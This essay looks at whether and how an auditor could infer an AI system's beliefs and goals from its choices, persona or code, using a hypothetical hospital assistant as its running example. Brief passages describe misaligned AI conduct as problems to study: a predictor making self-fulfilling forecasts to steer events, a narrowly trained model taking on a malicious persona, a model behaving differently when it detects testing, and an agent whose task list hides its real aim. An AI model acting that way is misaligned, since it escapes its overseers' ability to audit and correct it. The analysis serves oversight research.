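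Frankish also considers whether the one desire might be to predict the next word. He rejects this because an interpreter would then have to attribute extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words, which would be useless for predicting what the model does. Even if the model's goal is to play the chat game, it isn't obvious what its beliefs are about. It might believe that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or it might only believe that the *sentence* "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is good for making truthful-sounding moves. Frankish suspects that these are two descriptions of the same pattern.

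Frankish's account is less convincing for a coding agent. He says the chat game has no nonverbal moves, but an agent that deletes a file acts outside the conversation. An interpreter would probably have to attribute further goals to it, such as making the program work. Even for chatbots, Frankish keeps one desire, the desire to give an answer, because he thinks of an answer as something done for a reason. If that counts as a desire, then the hospital's printing program has one too. Belief would then require desire, but only in a sense so weak that attributing the desire tells us almost nothing about what the system might do.

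### A predictor designed to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have credences but no goals. They want it to explain the world from observations rather than act in it or try to imitate or please people. One of its two parts would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so the system wouldn't commit to one theory when several fit.

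If a doctor gave such a system a patient's notes, it would weigh various explanations of them by their probability and report how likely a given disease is overall. It would not recommend whether to order a test, because the expected-utility rule also requires utilities, which the doctor supplies.

A critic can object that training might produce goals anyway. A network that has to make very accurate predictions may do better if it plans how to use its computing time, and this planning might develop into goals about other things. A predictor can also affect what it predicts. For example, if it publicly predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded when its predictions come true could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, and would then be steering events even though it only outputs probabilities.

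Bengio and colleagues answer that training should leave the system no choice about what to answer. Given the data and the initial probabilities of the theories, the rules of probability determine one correct answer to each question, and training pushes the system towards that answer regardless of the consequences of giving it. A system that skewed its answers to bring about some outcome would be making errors, which more training should remove.

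This reply works well for an ideally trained system, but a real network only approximates the correct probabilities, and someone would have to check that its remaining errors don't all lean in one direction. The bank is also a special case because there may be no single correct answer, since announcing either that the bank is safe or that it will fail could make the announcement true. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, so that the answer doesn't depend on the prediction's effects.

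A user could still make the predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably make him rich and then taking that action. The predictor's credences would then guide action towards a goal, but the goal would be the user's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a credence must belong to something with its own desires. The predictor gives the same probabilities for the same reasons whether or not anyone uses them to get rich, so it would be strange if it began to believe them only when someone used them that way.

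### Which entity has the beliefs

For a language model, it isn't clear what "the system" is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss several candidates. One is the model itself, meaning the architecture and learned weights that thousands of conversations share. Most philosophers who have considered this option reject it because the model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires would predict what it does. Another candidate is the hardware, but several machines may handle parts of one conversation, and one machine may handle many conversations at once.

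Beckmann and Butlin think the best of the established candidates is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. They add two of their own, based on personas, which are stable characters with recognisable values and traits that a model can adopt. On their instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation during which the model has a single persona. On their model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, so the same mind can appear in many conversations.

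It matters whether "the AI" refers to the network or to a character it writes, because the character may have goals that the network lacks. Suppose a model is writing a story about a quack doctor who sells a useless tonic because he believes it works and wants to cure people. The network may represent the tonic as useless and want nothing. Someone who says that "the AI" has beliefs but no goals might then be right about the network but wrong about the doctor.

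Beckmann and Butlin review evidence suggesting that this separation works better for some characters than for others. In one study, models that played historical figures convincingly kept largely the same internal representations of which claims are true, so their beliefs, if that is what they are, seem not to depend on this kind of role. But training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a generally malicious persona, and the same study found that this changed its representations of truth more widely. Preferences can vary with the persona too. Another group found an internal signal that was strong for creative writing and weak for phishing emails under the model's usual helpful persona, but strong for phishing under the malicious one. If representations of truth and preferences both depend on the persona in this way, there may be no believer without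 goals apart from the persona.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran two small experiments on the model Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that gradually led it to talk like a conscious being. In the first, they kept its internal activity close to that of the ordinary assistant, but only while it was writing. Its activity while reading the user's messages, measured on the same scale, barely changed. They take this to suggest that the persona is active only when the model writes. They consider the possibility that "the persona speaks but the model listens". If so, whatever reads a patient's notes might not be the character that wants to help her.

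They prefer to say that the persona continues through the user's turns, because the model is ready to return to it. In the second experiment, they altered the stored activity from the model's earlier replies and then asked the model who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times when the activity was unaltered, and a language model all ten times when it was altered. So a persona can persist through what the model retains from its earlier replies. Both experiments are preliminary and concern one model.

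Whether characters can want anything is also disputed. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters against what it calls "illusionism", the view that they are merely illusory. If characters are illusory, so are their goals, and the network could still have beliefs without desires. On the realist view, the hospital's assistant may well have goals even if the network that produces it has none.

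To explain why the assistant sent a patient home, an auditor therefore has to take the belief and the goal from the same entity. Suppose the assistant was playing a gentle but overconfident doctor, who sent the patient home because he thought she was well. An auditor who found a high probability of disease somewhere in the network, and knew that the character disliked hurting people, might wrongly conclude that the assistant thought she was ill and wanted to spare her the needle.

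## How the same choices fit different beliefs

Suppose the hospital's assistant were perfectly rational, always following the expected-utility rule, and the auditor knew what it would choose in every possible situation. He wouldn't have to allow for errors in its reasoning, but he still couldn't work out how likely it thinks the disease is. Whichever credences explain its choices, quite different ones explain them equally well when combined with different utilities.

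### Trading credence against utility

Under the expected-utility rule, an agent's choices depend only on the products of its credences and utilities, so we can raise a credence and shrink the corresponding utilities without changing those choices.

To show this, let $P$ be the agent's credences and $u$ its utilities. Pick any other credences $Q$ that give probability zero to exactly the same states as $P$. For all the remaining states, define new utilities by

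$$u'(a,s)=u(a,s)\,\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

The expected utility of an action $a$ under the new credences and utilities is then

$$\sum_s Q(s)\,u'(a,s)=\sum_s Q(s)\,u(a,s)\,\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The $Q$s cancel, so every action has the same expected utility as before. An agent with $Q$ and $u'$ therefore makes the same choices as an agent with $P$ and $u$.

Here are two assistants related in this way, both deciding whether to test a patient:

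| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the patient is ill | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Utility of not testing an ill patient | −10 | −1 |
| Utility of not testing a healthy patient | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of testing an ill patient | −1 | −0.1 |
| Utility of testing a healthy patient | −1 | −1.9 |
| Expected utility of not testing | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected utility of testing | −1 | −1 |

For A, not testing is worth 0.05 × −10 + 0.95 × 0 = −0.5, and testing is worth −1 whether or not the patient is ill. For B, not testing is worth 0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5, and testing is worth 0.5 × −0.1 + 0.5 × −1.9 = −1. Both therefore send the patient home without testing. B's credence that the patient is ill is ten times A's, but its utilities for an ill patient are a tenth of A's. Its credence that she is healthy is 0.5, compared with A's 0.95, but its utilities for a healthy patient are 1.9 times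 A's.

A and B also agree about every other decision. If testing became free and painless, so that it had no downside for A, the formula implies that it would have none for B either, and both would order the test.

New evidence doesn't make the two assistants choose differently. Suppose the patient develops a symptom that both assistants know to be 19 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. A's credence in the disease rises to 0.5, so A now values not testing at −5 and testing at −1. B's credence rises to 0.95, so B values not testing at −0.95 and testing at −0.19. Both now order the test, and both regard not testing as five times as bad as testing.

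Betting prices alone don't identify credences either. Suppose A values a dollar equally whether or not the patient is ill, and will pay at most 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if she is ill. B values a dollar 19 times as much if she is healthy as if she is ill, so it will also pay at most 5 cents, although its credence that she is ill is 0.5. Treating these prices as credences would give 0.05 for both, which is right for A but far too low for B.

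The auditor can learn how much each state counts in a decision. If the patient is ill, testing is better than not testing by 9 for A and by 0.9 for B, and multiplying each difference by that assistant's credence gives 0.45 for both. He can also learn which states the assistant gives probability zero, but only if he assumes that it cares what happens in every state. An assistant that ignores what its actions would lead to in an earthquake may be certain that there won't be one, or it may think one quite likely and not care what happens in it.

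### Whether assistant B is a serious rival

B has strange values. It minds testing a patient who turns out to be healthy 19 times as much as testing one who turns out to be ill, although the needle is the same for both. It also minds testing a healthy patient nearly twice as much as failing to test an ill one. We would doubt an interpretation that attributed these values to a human doctor.

It is easier to see how an AI could come to have values like B's. Suppose the developers wanted to reduce unnecessary testing. In training, they took off two points for every test of a healthy patient, one point for every illness the assistant missed, and nothing for a test that found the disease. If the assistant adopted this scoring as its goal and had a credence of 0.5 that the patient had the disease, it would value not testing at −0.5 and testing at −1, as A and B do. It would disagree with A about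 some other decisions, but its values would be close to B's and would have come from an ordinary, if unwise, way of training.

The developers would also have to correct A and B differently. If half of such patients are ill, teaching A the true rate would lead it to value not testing at −5 and start ordering tests. Teaching B the rate would not change its choices, because B already knows it.

Some rivals are much less credible. We could give an assistant a credence of 0.999 in the disease and still keep A's choices, but testing a healthy patient would then have to lose it 950 points, and leaving an ill one untested only about half a point. It is hard to think of any training that would produce those values. The auditor can therefore rank the rivals by plausibility, but he has to base the ranking on what he knows about how people build and train such systems, because the assistant's choices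 fit all the rivals.

### When actions are propositions too

The rescaling depends on separating actions from states and letting utility depend on both. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, which draws on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, does without the separation. "The assistant orders a test", "the patient is ill" and "the patient recovers" are all propositions. The agent has a credence in each and also gives each a desirability, which measures how welcome the news would be that it is true. As Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains, the desirability of a proposition is an average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then

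$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

The agent performs whichever action it would most like to learn that it was performing.

Choices don't fix credences in this theory either. Take any credences $P$ and desirabilities $V$, choose four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and let

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,(cV(X)+d),\qquad V'(X)=\frac{aV(X)+b}{cV(X)+d}$$

The new pair gives the same preferences if the four numbers meet three conditions. First, $ad-bc$ must be positive, which keeps the propositions in the same order of desirability. Second, $cV(X)+d$ must be positive for every proposition with a positive probability, because otherwise some new probabilities would be zero or negative. Third, $cV(X)+d$ must equal 1 when $X$ is bound to be true, such as "the patient is ill or she isn't", so that $X$ still has probability 1.

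For example, suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.2 that the patient is ill and 0.8 that she is healthy. Her being ill has a desirability of −4, and her being healthy has a desirability of 1, so the average weighted by credence is 0. Let $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=-0.5$ and $d=1$, and suppose every proposition has a desirability below 2. The new credence that she is ill is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, with a desirability of about −1.33. The new credence that she is healthy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, with a desirability of 2. The same preferences therefore fit both an assistant that thinks the patient is probably healthy and one that thinks she is probably ill.

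*Probability is real and value is complex* uses a picture, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant, to show why the same preferences can fit different probabilities. Each proposition is an arrow from a fixed point. The arrow's horizontal distance is the proposition's probability, and its vertical distance is the probability times the desirability, so its slope is the desirability. When A and B can't both be true, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B. If we rotate the whole picture a little, the sums still hold and the slopes stay in the same order, but each arrow has a different horizontal distance. The preferences therefore determine how the arrows are arranged but leave some choice about which direction represents probability.

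In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or a right path and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. She goes left, because more is at stake in Left World. After a rotation of 30 degrees, she treats going left as evidence that she is in Right World, where going left is a mistake. She still goes left, because the two paths in Left World now differ in value by almost 4 instead of 2.

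This makes some of the rival interpretations look odd. A choice isn't normally evidence about the facts that determine how it turns out, and it would be strange for a medical assistant to think a patient more likely to be ill just because it had decided not to test her. An auditor who assumes that the assistant doesn't think this way can rule out many of the transformed credences, but he didn't get that assumption from the assistant's choices.

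If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the transformation cannot change the credences. If $c$ is positive, $cV(X)+d$ is negative for a sufficiently terrible proposition, and if $c$ is negative, $cV(X)+d$ is negative for a sufficiently wonderful one. So $c$ must be zero and $d$ must be 1, and only the scale of desirability can change. Demski states that the probabilities are unique if and only if desirability is unbounded above and below. This isn't much help to the auditor, because no finite record of choices could show that an assistant's desirabilities are unlimited, and nothing about a medical assistant suggests that they are.

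Even with limits, the credences have less freedom here than they do under the rescaling. Any two equally desirable propositions keep the ratio between their probabilities. A proposition keeps its probability if that probability is zero or if the proposition is exactly as desirable as one that is certain to be true. So if the assistant doesn't care at all whether a coin lands heads, its preferences fix its credence in heads. But a medical assistant presumably cares whether its patient is ill, so its credence that the patient is ill can vary.

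### Theorems that recover credences from choices

These results seem to conflict with a representation theorem that Leonard Savage published in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, an observer can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. One condition is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) explain that such theorems typically give a unique set of credences, and utilities that are unique except for their scale. If so, the auditor should be able to infer the assistant's credence in the disease from its choices.

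The credences are unique only among representations in which each outcome has the same utility in every state. A's utilities meet this condition, because a needle lowers A's utility by the same amount whether the patient is ill or healthy, but B's don't. Since A and B have the same preferences, Savage's theorem gives both a credence of 0.05, which misdescribes B.

People's utilities can also vary with the state of the world. A man may value money much less if he is too ill to spend it. If he won't pay much for a ticket that wins when he is seriously ill, he may think the illness unlikely, or he may just have little use for the winnings.

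Even someone who insists on constant utilities has to decide what has constant utility. "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, shows this with bets in two currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next year, and a woman will pay the same for a ticket that wins a dollar in the first case as for one that wins a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, her credence in each is a half. But 100 yen will be worth a dollar in the first case and only 50 cents in the second, so she will pay twice as much for a ticket that wins 100 yen in the first case as for one that wins 100 yen in the second. An observer who assumes that yen have constant utility will conclude from the same preferences that her credences are two thirds and one third.

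Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, work within Savage's framework but let utility depend on which event occurs, so the credences are no longer unique. They then give an economic reason for picking one set of credences as the agent's subjective probabilities. That may be a sensible convention for economists, but the auditor also needs a reason to think that the assistant has those credences.

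### Whether there is a fact about the credence

If the same choices fit credences of 0.05 and 0.5, someone might conclude that there is no fact about which credence the assistant has. The argument would be:

1. Only an agent's choices could make it the case that it has one credence rather than another.
2. An agent's choices fit many different credences.
3. So there is no fact about which of those credences it has.

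The mathematics supports only the second premise. Demski leans towards the conclusion, suggesting that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". A reader replies in the comments that the physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced probabilities through conditions on coherent belief, without mentioning utility. Jaynes's approach gives probability a meaning of its own, but it doesn't help anyone infer a particular agent's credences from its choices.

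Meacham and Weisberg deny that preferences settle what someone believes. A bank machine's behaviour fits the description of a tireless human teller, but the machine isn't one. As they put it, "Representation is one thing, reality is another". They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but doesn't change his preferences. Holmes now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, a representation theorem would assign him the credences he had before the blow, which he no longer has.

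An opponent can say that the case is impossible, because credences and utilities are whatever explains someone's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption about psychology, which the theorem doesn't prove. They find the assumption implausible because beliefs are connected to fear, anger, perception and memory as well as to preference. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no reason to think the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief.

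Holmes no longer maximises expected utility, so someone who thinks all real agents do might not find his example convincing. A and B are a better example here, because both maximise expected utility perfectly and still differ.

We could define "credence" as the number that Savage's theorem provides. Meacham and Weisberg object that we would then need a reason to think this number is what we were interested in. The auditor wants to know whether better medical judgement would improve the assistant's decisions. On this definition B has a credence of 0.05, so he would wrongly expect B to order more tests if it were taught that half of such patients are ill.

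Lyle Zynda (2000) takes a middle position. He points out that we could replace probabilities with another scale, such as scores from 1 to 10, and change the rule of choice to match, without altering anyone's preferences. He concludes that only the features shared by all such representations are real. For example, it may be a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that the difference is 0.5. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. We would decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but we would have to think about whether to stake it on Bush being an alien or on Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the difference in credence is much larger in the first case.

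Zynda's position is also unstable once utilities can vary with the state. A thinks the patient is probably healthy, but we have seen that the same choices fit a credence of 0.999 that she is ill. If only the features shared by all the representations are real, there is no fact about whether the assistant thinks she is more likely to be ill than healthy. At most, there would be facts about what it is certain of.

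Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), reject defining credences by preferences. They imagine a monk who has credences but is indifferent to everything, so he has no preferences from which to construct them. He resembles the indifferent weather watchers, and a functionalist who denies that they have beliefs will say the same about him. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses state-dependent utility and argues that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

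Another comment on Demski's post mentions a practical example from finance. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if the stock market crashes sells for 10 cents. Buyers may think a crash is only 5% likely but expect a dollar to be worth twice as much to them afterwards. Traders price such tickets using "risk-neutral" probabilities, which treat a dollar as worth the same whether or not the market crashes, so the probability they use for a crash is 10%. Both descriptions lead to the same price, which makes the price poor evidence of how likely the buyers think a crash is, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about how likely they think it is.

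For an AI, the answer may depend on how the system works. Suppose one program estimates the probability of disease as 0.05, looks up A's utilities in a table and multiplies them together. Another does the same with 0.5 and B's utilities. The two make identical decisions but clearly differ in how likely they take the disease to be, since an engineer could point to the number and to the medical records from which the program calculated it. A third program stores only the products: −0.5 for leaving the patient untested if she is ill, −0.05 for testing her if she is ill, and −0.95 for testing her if she is healthy. It also makes the same decisions, but nothing in it corresponds to a credence of 0.05 rather than 0.5, so it is much more plausible that there is no fact about which credence it has. A language model could resemble any of these programs, and we couldn't tell which from its choices.

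## What is lost when the agent may be irrational

A rational assistant's choices show how much each state counts in its decisions, though not its credence in the disease. They also show that it would rather test an ill patient than leave her untested. The auditor can infer these things only because he assumes that the assistant follows the expected-utility rule. Real agents forget things, misjudge risks and fall into habits. If the auditor allows for every possible failing of this kind, the assistant's choices fit any goal, including the opposite of its real one.

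Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They had people in mind and were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from her actions, usually so that an AI can help her get it. The proof does not depend on the agent being human, so it also applies when people watch an AI.

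### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An agent's policy, written $\pi$, specifies which action it takes in each situation. Its reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the agent wants it. A planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so that

$$\pi=p(R)$$

The planner covers everything between an agent's goals and its actions, such as its reasoning, shortcuts and biases. A perfectly rational planner produces the policy that earns the most reward in the long run, while a greedy one takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

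Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows how the environment works and knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. More watching would teach the observer nothing. The only remaining task is to split the policy into the right planner and the right reward function.

If an agent may be irrational, an observer can't infer its reward function from its behaviour alone. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, namely the one that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, infinitely many pairs of planner and reward function fit the agent's behaviour. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

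Suppose the hospital's assistant never orders a test for anyone. One explanation is that it wants its patients to be well and thinks the disease is very rare. Armstrong and Mindermann's method also gives three "degenerate" explanations:

| Planner | Reward for sending a patient home | Reward for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
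| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

An assistant that ignores reward has no goals and sends patients home out of habit. The greedy assistant sends them home because it values doing so for its own sake. The anti-greedy assistant would much rather test everyone, but it sends them home because it always chooses the action it wants least.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, reports a proof that an observer can recover a rational agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that work differently enough. This doesn't help with an agent that may be irrational, because the same method will produce degenerate pairs that fit whatever the agent does in the second environment.

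Mistakes about the reward could lead to large losses. Suppose an AI has to choose once between two options for a woman, and doesn't know which she would love and which she would hate. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is at most half of the worst possible loss, and any other way of choosing could have a higher expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a general version of this result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function that makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

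### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The result so far isn't very surprising, since the observer has assumed nothing about planners. Scientists also face infinitely many theories that fit their data, and they usually follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that counted against the angels would also count against general relativity, but we reject the angels as a needless complication. The auditor might hope to reject the anti-greedy assistant for the same reason.

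Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

1. A program for any pair that fits the policy becomes a program for the policy if we add one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair if we add a few short instructions, such as "produce this policy whatever the reward is" and "the reward is always 0".
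3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

If $K$ is the length of the shortest program and $p_\pi$ is the planner that always produces $\pi$, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions.

We can also take the true pair of planner and rewards, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner undo the reversal before using them. The new pair is about as simple as the true one and produces the same behaviour, but it has the opposite goal. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an assistant that wants its patients to be well and reasons competently from one that wants them to be ill and always acts against that goal.

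The argument requires $c$ to be small, but the size of $c$ depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they admit that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained that the constant in the submitted version could be large, in which case an enormous number of pairs would count as among the simplest. The reviewer asked for an upper bound but thought the central claim probably held.

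Even a small $c$ might matter. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit of program, so ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. If reversing the signs twice took ten digits, the auditor could more or less ignore the explanation that the assistant wants its patients ill. But he would lower that explanation's probability by the same factor for every assistant, however it behaved, so his confidence would come from his choice of programming language rather than from anything he had seen the assistant do.

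Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger conjecture, that the true pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would lead the observer to the wrong answer. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate account of a person's planner would have to give the size of this bias for her and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. In two of them the agent never makes a mistake, and in the anti-greedy one it always makes the worst possible mistake.

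A critic can reply that the true pair may be complicated and still be the simplest that fits the behaviour, which is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces a chess computer's moves probably looks ahead and scores positions, much as the computer does. If the shortest program for human behaviour also works out plans from goals, the degenerate pairs would have to contain that program and would be slightly longer.

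Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that separating goals from biases takes information that behaviour doesn't contain. People from different cultures explain the same actions differently, and some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. This is reasonable evidence about humans, but it seems weaker for a chess computer, and it is hard to say whether a language model is more like a human or a chess computer. Even if the conjecture is false, the weaker result still implies that simplicity gives the auditor little reason to choose between opposite goals.

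Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores reward, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude it either, since nothing is simpler than a reward of 0. Requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. An observer could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but that could still allow the interpretation that the assistant ignores reward when it treats patients with even-numbered files and is greedy with the rest.

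### From goals to beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about preferences, but they list false beliefs among the ways in which people fall short of rationality. In their set-up, an agent's beliefs have to be part of its planner, because the reward function represents only what it wants. We can make this explicit by dividing the planner into the agent's beliefs $b$ and its method of choosing $m$:

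$$\pi=m(b,R)$$

The observer now has three unknowns and still has only the policy to work from.

In an example from their appendix, the belief attributed to an agent changes with the goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the tens. She is rational in both cases, but her beliefs about who will win are opposite.

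To apply the result to beliefs, we need two assumptions beyond those of the theorem. The first is that the rival planners contain different beliefs, not just different ways of reasoning from the same ones. The planner that ignores reward is a poor example because it doesn't use any beliefs, and an interpretationist would probably say it has none. The second assumption is that the auditor has no other evidence about what the assistant believes, such as the activity inside its network.

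If these assumptions hold, even an auditor who knew the assistant's goals couldn't work out its beliefs. Assistant A loses 10 points if it leaves an ill patient untested and 1 point whenever it tests, and it has a credence of 0.05 that this patient is ill. Another assistant, C, could have exactly the same utilities but a credence of 0.5, and a bias that makes it divide the odds of disease by 19 before it decides. A credence of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so C acts as if the odds were 1 to 19, a probability of 0.05, and sends the patient home, as A does.

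If the patient develops a symptom that is 19 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, A's credence rises to 0.5 and C's rises to 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. C divides these odds by 19 and acts on a probability of 0.5, so both assistants order the test. They will make the same choice whatever the evidence and however burdensome the test, because C's bias exactly cancels the effect of their different beliefs. The bias isn't especially far-fetched, since a system penalised in training for false alarms might learn to act as if bad news were less likely than it thinks.

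The auditor could tell A from C if he both knew the reward and assumed that the assistant followed the expected-utility rule. He could then vary the burden of the test until the assistant changed its decision. An assistant with A's utilities for untested patients and a credence of 0.05 should start testing when the burden falls below half a point. But he would be wrong about C, because C doesn't follow the rule.

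Economists have inferred beliefs in roughly this way. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that recovered servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers took the reward as known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and assumed that the players chose rationally. They also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. Rawat and Rust calculate that an agent with ten situations and two actions reveals only ten independent choice probabilities, but describing its beliefs about where each action leads could take 200 numbers.

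People who want to learn goals face the same difficulty. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes, a learned reward can include a traveller's beliefs if the model leaves out something that matters to her. For example, if a driver avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed, a program might conclude that she dislikes bridges. Even a correct account of someone's beliefs may not be enough to determine her values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) supposes that an observer has a model of a person's beliefs and knows her feedback on an AI's behaviour, and defines the ambiguity that remains about what she values. This ambiguity doesn't depend on what her values are.

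### Whether the true split matters

Someone who only wants to predict an agent doesn't need to know its true planner and reward. If the auditor already knows what the assistant will do with every patient, he can use whichever explanation he likes. Armstrong agrees that this is true of the angels, since a physicist could make the same predictions with or without them.

He argues that preferences are different because someone might program an AI to satisfy them. A reader's comment on his post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. An AI might conclude that the man doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because of some limitation, or that he wants heroin and avoids it by mistake. Both conclusions fit his behavior, but an AI that acted on the second would do him great harm.

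The auditor needs the true split because he wants to improve the assistant. If A underrates the disease, better medical knowledge would help it. C's credence may already be accurate, in which case the developers would have to correct its bias instead.

The true split can also matter for prediction when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust note that an observer can always fit an agent's choices perfectly by setting its reward for each action to the logarithm of how often it takes that action. This is close to the greedy assistant's reward for doing whatever it does. Such a reward may give wrong predictions if the world starts to work differently, because an agent with other goals might change its behaviour. They add that some predictions about new circumstances are correct whichever of the fitting rewards is the true one, so an observer does not always need to identify the true reward.

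In practice, the auditor won't know the whole policy either. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that results on recovering an agent's goals typically assume that its behaviour doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. A language model that can detect when someone is testing it breaks this assumption.

Another objection is that the auditor should look for the simplest explanation of many agents together. Suppose the developers train a hundred assistants that share one planner but have different goals and behave differently. That planner can't ignore reward, or the assistants would all behave alike. But it could still be greedy, with each assistant rewarded for doing whatever it does. The auditor could exclude this by requiring each assistant's reward function to be simple on its own, not just the collection as a whole. He still couldn't exclude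 a planner that always works against the assistant's goals, because it would produce the same behavior if he reversed all hundred reward functions.

### Reading the agent's code

An auditor who examines how the assistant works, instead of its behaviour, still has to know what its internal variables represent. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Reading the program would show whether she wanted the money or Bob only if the variable called "P_win" really represents her chance of winning, and brains don't come with named variables.

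In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong contrasts black-box access to an agent with white-box access, which also reveals its algorithm. What he calls structured white-box access adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. He argues that white-box access alone doesn't provide these labels.

Suppose an agent's code has two modules that receive observations and send their results to a third, which chooses an action. An observer could label either of the first two "beliefs" and the other "preferences", and the code's structure would be the same. The observer could also treat both as channels that only pass information along, and attribute all the significant processing to the third module. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity is very effective at choosing between algorithms that produce the same behaviour, but not at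 choosing between labels for one algorithm. It tends to favour treating the modules as channels, because that doesn't require specifying where one module ends and another begins.

Labels in plain English can mislead as well. A programmer could give a coding agent a task list, then add one function that writes each task as its opposite and another that reverses it when the agent reads the list. The agent would behave the same, but anyone who opened the list would see the opposite of what the agent was trying to do.

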